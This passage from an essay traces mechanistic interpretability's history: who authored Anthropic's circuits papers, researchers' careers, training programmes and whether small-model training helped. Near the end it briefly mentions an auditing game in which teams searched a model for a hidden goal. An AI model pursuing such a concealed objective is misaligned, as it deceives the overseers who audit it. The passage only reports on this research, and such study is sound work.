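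The author lists also leave out people who gave advice. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard is only on the 2022 list, as a core contributor, but he also corresponded with Anthropic's team about the 2021 paper and reviewed an early version of the 2025 one. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Lee Sharkey reviewed it too, although by then none of them worked at Anthropic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June, and say that the workspace paper was still changing then, partly in response to their queries.

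Unpublished work, such as Ryan Greenblatt's "is" or "was" study at Redwood, is missing altogether.

The lists can also overstate continuity. Many of the 25 authors in 2021 had helped build Anthropic's general infrastructure for training models, so some of those who reappear may never have studied a circuit. The lists also miss people who continued elsewhere, because the five later ones all come from one company. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata, for example, worked on OpenAI's automatic labelling method, and Goh also worked on its sparse autoencoders for GPT-4. Counting them, at least four of the nine Distill authors went on to interpret language models.

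### Some careers

Olah went from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he was the contact author for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers. Batson was the contact author in 2025, and Lindsey supervised the 2026 project. Olah, Carter, Henighan, Jermyn and Batson wrote a note about open roles on the interpretability team in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), so people from the small-model period had some influence on who joined next.

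Carter is missing from the 2021 and 2022 lists and returns in 2023. Only Olah and Henighan are on all four Anthropic lists from 2021 to 2025. Henighan's 2021 credit was for core infrastructure, not core research, which suggests that knowing how to run experiments on Anthropic's systems was part of what lasted.

Nanda came to interpretability through Olah's research on image models. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had heard neural networks were inscrutable black boxes and found this "extremely depressing". Reading about Olah's work, including the neurons for curves and for Donald Trump, made him think that people might be able to understand networks completely. Olah later became his boss at Anthropic. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, wrote TransformerLens, and went on to run a team at Google DeepMind.

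Several people who came later had also studied small models, but outside Anthropic. Conmy worked on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and on ACDC before joining Google DeepMind. Tom Lieberum looked for induction heads in public models as a master's student and later led DeepMind's study of Chinchilla. Hoagy Cunningham trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with Sharkey and then moved to Anthropic, where he is on the 2025 list. Nanda later praised his work there on probes that detect requests for help with bioweapons or cybercrime. Callum McDougall, also on the 2025 list, wrote the public copy of Anthropic's feature pages.

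Others came from work less connected to very small models. Wes Gurnee co-wrote a 2024 paper with Nanda and others on how chat models refuse requests, was a core contributor to attribution graphs, and conceived the Jacobian lens with Lindsey. Subhash Kantamneni also co-wrote the 2026 paper. He had earlier found the number helix in models of 6 to 8 billion parameters with the physicist Max Tegmark, and had published doubts about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Mateusz Piotrowski built circuit-tracer as an Anthropic Fellow in 2025, and a year later wrote the first version of the Jacobian lens with Gurnee.

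The vision group broke up gradually. In 2021, seven of its nine members published another Distill article together, about neurons in a model that connects images with text. Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim are on none of the later lists. They may have left the field, but their absence is weak evidence of that, because Goh and Cammarata are missing from those lists too.

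### Learning on small models

By 2022 a newcomer could learn the methods without working for the people who had developed them. Anthropic's site for this research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, offers exercises on how networks implement algorithms in their weights, along with some very rough video talks. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda talks through the 2021 paper for three hours. He had left Anthropic by then and stressed that the opinions were his own.

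Courses such as ARENA and Redwood's REMIX bootcamp gave newcomers deadlines and peers to learn with. ARENA's exercises on induction heads and the IOI circuit suit beginners because the models run on modest hardware and the teacher knows roughly what students should find.

MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. It became a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Nanda is one of its mentors. Some of his students studied a single attention head in GPT-2 small, while two others helped him test the Jacobian lens on a model with 27 billion parameters.

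Conmy, Lieberum and Cunningham all learned on small models and ended up at large AI companies. Their success makes them easy to trace. People who finish a course and then change careers rarely publish a paper, and the researcher who left after six months is unusual mainly because they wrote about it.

Even a complete record of what happened to trainees would be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher's later output is

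$$y=q+\tau s,$$

where $q$ is ability, $s$ is 1 for people who trained on small models and 0 for everyone else, and $\tau$ is what the training adds. The difference between the two groups' average outputs is then

$$\bar y_1-\bar y_0=\tau+(\bar q_1-\bar q_0).$$

If more able people are also more likely to apply and get in, the second term is positive and the training looks better than it is. This was probably the case, because the field was popular and well funded, so training programs could choose among applicants. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as saying that mechanistic interpretability is what excites people most before they start a PhD, and they point to millions of dollars in grants from effective altruist charities.

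### A community as well as a method

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word "mechanistic" often reflects who did the research more than how they did it. They distinguish four uses of the word. The narrowest covers only research that finds causal steps inside a network between input and output. A broader one covers any study of a model's weights or activations. The third covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and the fourth covers all interpretability research.

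They trace the confusion to the move from images to language. Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Saliency was then the dominant method in computer vision, so the distinction was useful. But language-model researchers were already studying neurons, attention heads and the geometry of activations. Their BlackboxNLP workshop had started in 2018, and the main conference in natural language processing gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

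The newcomers from the circuits side knew little of this. Many came from outside language processing, often because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, where many established language researchers never saw them. Reading lists in popular guides to the subject still often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Some language researchers complained publicly that the new community was reinventing their methods.

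Part of Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument is circular. They assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and professional network, so their categories unsurprisingly follow networks. Their examples of inconsistent labelling are better evidence. In a 2022 guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the fact-editing work to which he attributed the technique. Gradient-based attribution also came back into mechanistic work, although "mechanistic" was originally used to distinguish circuits from saliency methods, many of which use gradients.

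They do credit the circuits researchers' work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, when earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. They also say that the mechanistic community is responsible for the field's new popularity.

Methods that seem to come from small-model work may also have come from older language research. By 2019, critics of probing had shown that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A researcher who tests a sparse autoencoder on a random network could have learned to do so from that literature without reading about circuits. Language researchers had also been using sparse codes since at least 2018.

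The people and methods behind the production-model papers also came from several places. Adam Pearce was a core contributor to attribution graphs and helped build the interactive displays for the Jacobian lens. In 2021 he had published a study with Tolga Bolukbasi, Wattenberg and others on how interpretations of neurons in BERT, an older language model, can mislead. The Jacobian lens builds on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The Jacobian lens also resembles earlier work by Hernandez and others, who averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to describe how a language model gets from a subject to a fact about it.

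Ideas also came from mathematics and neuroscience. Yihe Dong and two co-authors had already derived the 2021 paper's sum of paths while studying what such networks can express. Sparse coding came from neuroscience, as did the theory of consciousness that later guided the 2026 paper's experiments.

### Did training on small models help?

Ameisen and colleagues marked eight of the 2025 paper's 27 authors as core contributors, which allows a crude test. If experience with small models made people much better at this work, people with that experience should be over-represented among the eight.

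Eleven of the 27 authors had been on at least one of the four earlier author lists. These were three of the eight core contributors (38%) and eight of the other 19 authors (42%). Without the 2023 paper, the figures are none of the eight and five of the 19. So on this measure, people from the earlier papers weren't more likely than newcomers to lead the work on a production model.

This comparison is weak. The groups are tiny, and an asterisk on an author list is a poor measure of contribution, especially for managers. Some people counted as inexperienced, including Cunningham and McDougall, had worked on small models elsewhere. Those who really had no such experience worked beside people like Olah and Batson and could have learned from them. If they did, the skills carried over, but comparing the two groups wouldn't show it.

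Any employer that selects on performance will also hide part of the effect of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training adds 2 points to a researcher's output and a company hires only people whose output is exactly 10. Without training, the trained recruits would have produced only 8. Inside the company, they perform as well as the untrained recruits, so the training appears worthless even though it added 2 points to everyone who had it. Real hiring is much less exact, so the effect is only partly hidden.

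Some of the small-model work also reached people through publications. Researchers who froze attention patterns to build attribution graphs in 2025 could have learned the technique from "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), whether or not they had ever trained a two-layer transformer. The work of capable newcomers who had read the earlier research therefore can't show what would have happened without it.

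Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, estimated that the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds, so the first researchers probably didn't do most of the later work. They also didn't always keep using the methods they had learned. Nanda told Wiblin that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are older than mechanistic interpretability and simple enough to learn quickly.

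An experiment could test the skills claim more directly. Researchers could recruit capable programmers who are new to interpretability and randomly assign half to a month of exercises on small models and half to a month of exercises on larger ones. Both groups would then investigate the same unfamiliar model, and judges who didn't know which training each person had received would score their explanations. Random assignment would control for differences in ability, though the result would apply to a month of training and not to years of research.

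Anthropic's auditing game could serve as the final task, but it would need many teams. According to Nanda, one team had a member in New York who found the model's hidden goal before his colleagues on the West Coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well. When individuals differ that much, a contest among a few teams would reveal little about how they had trained.
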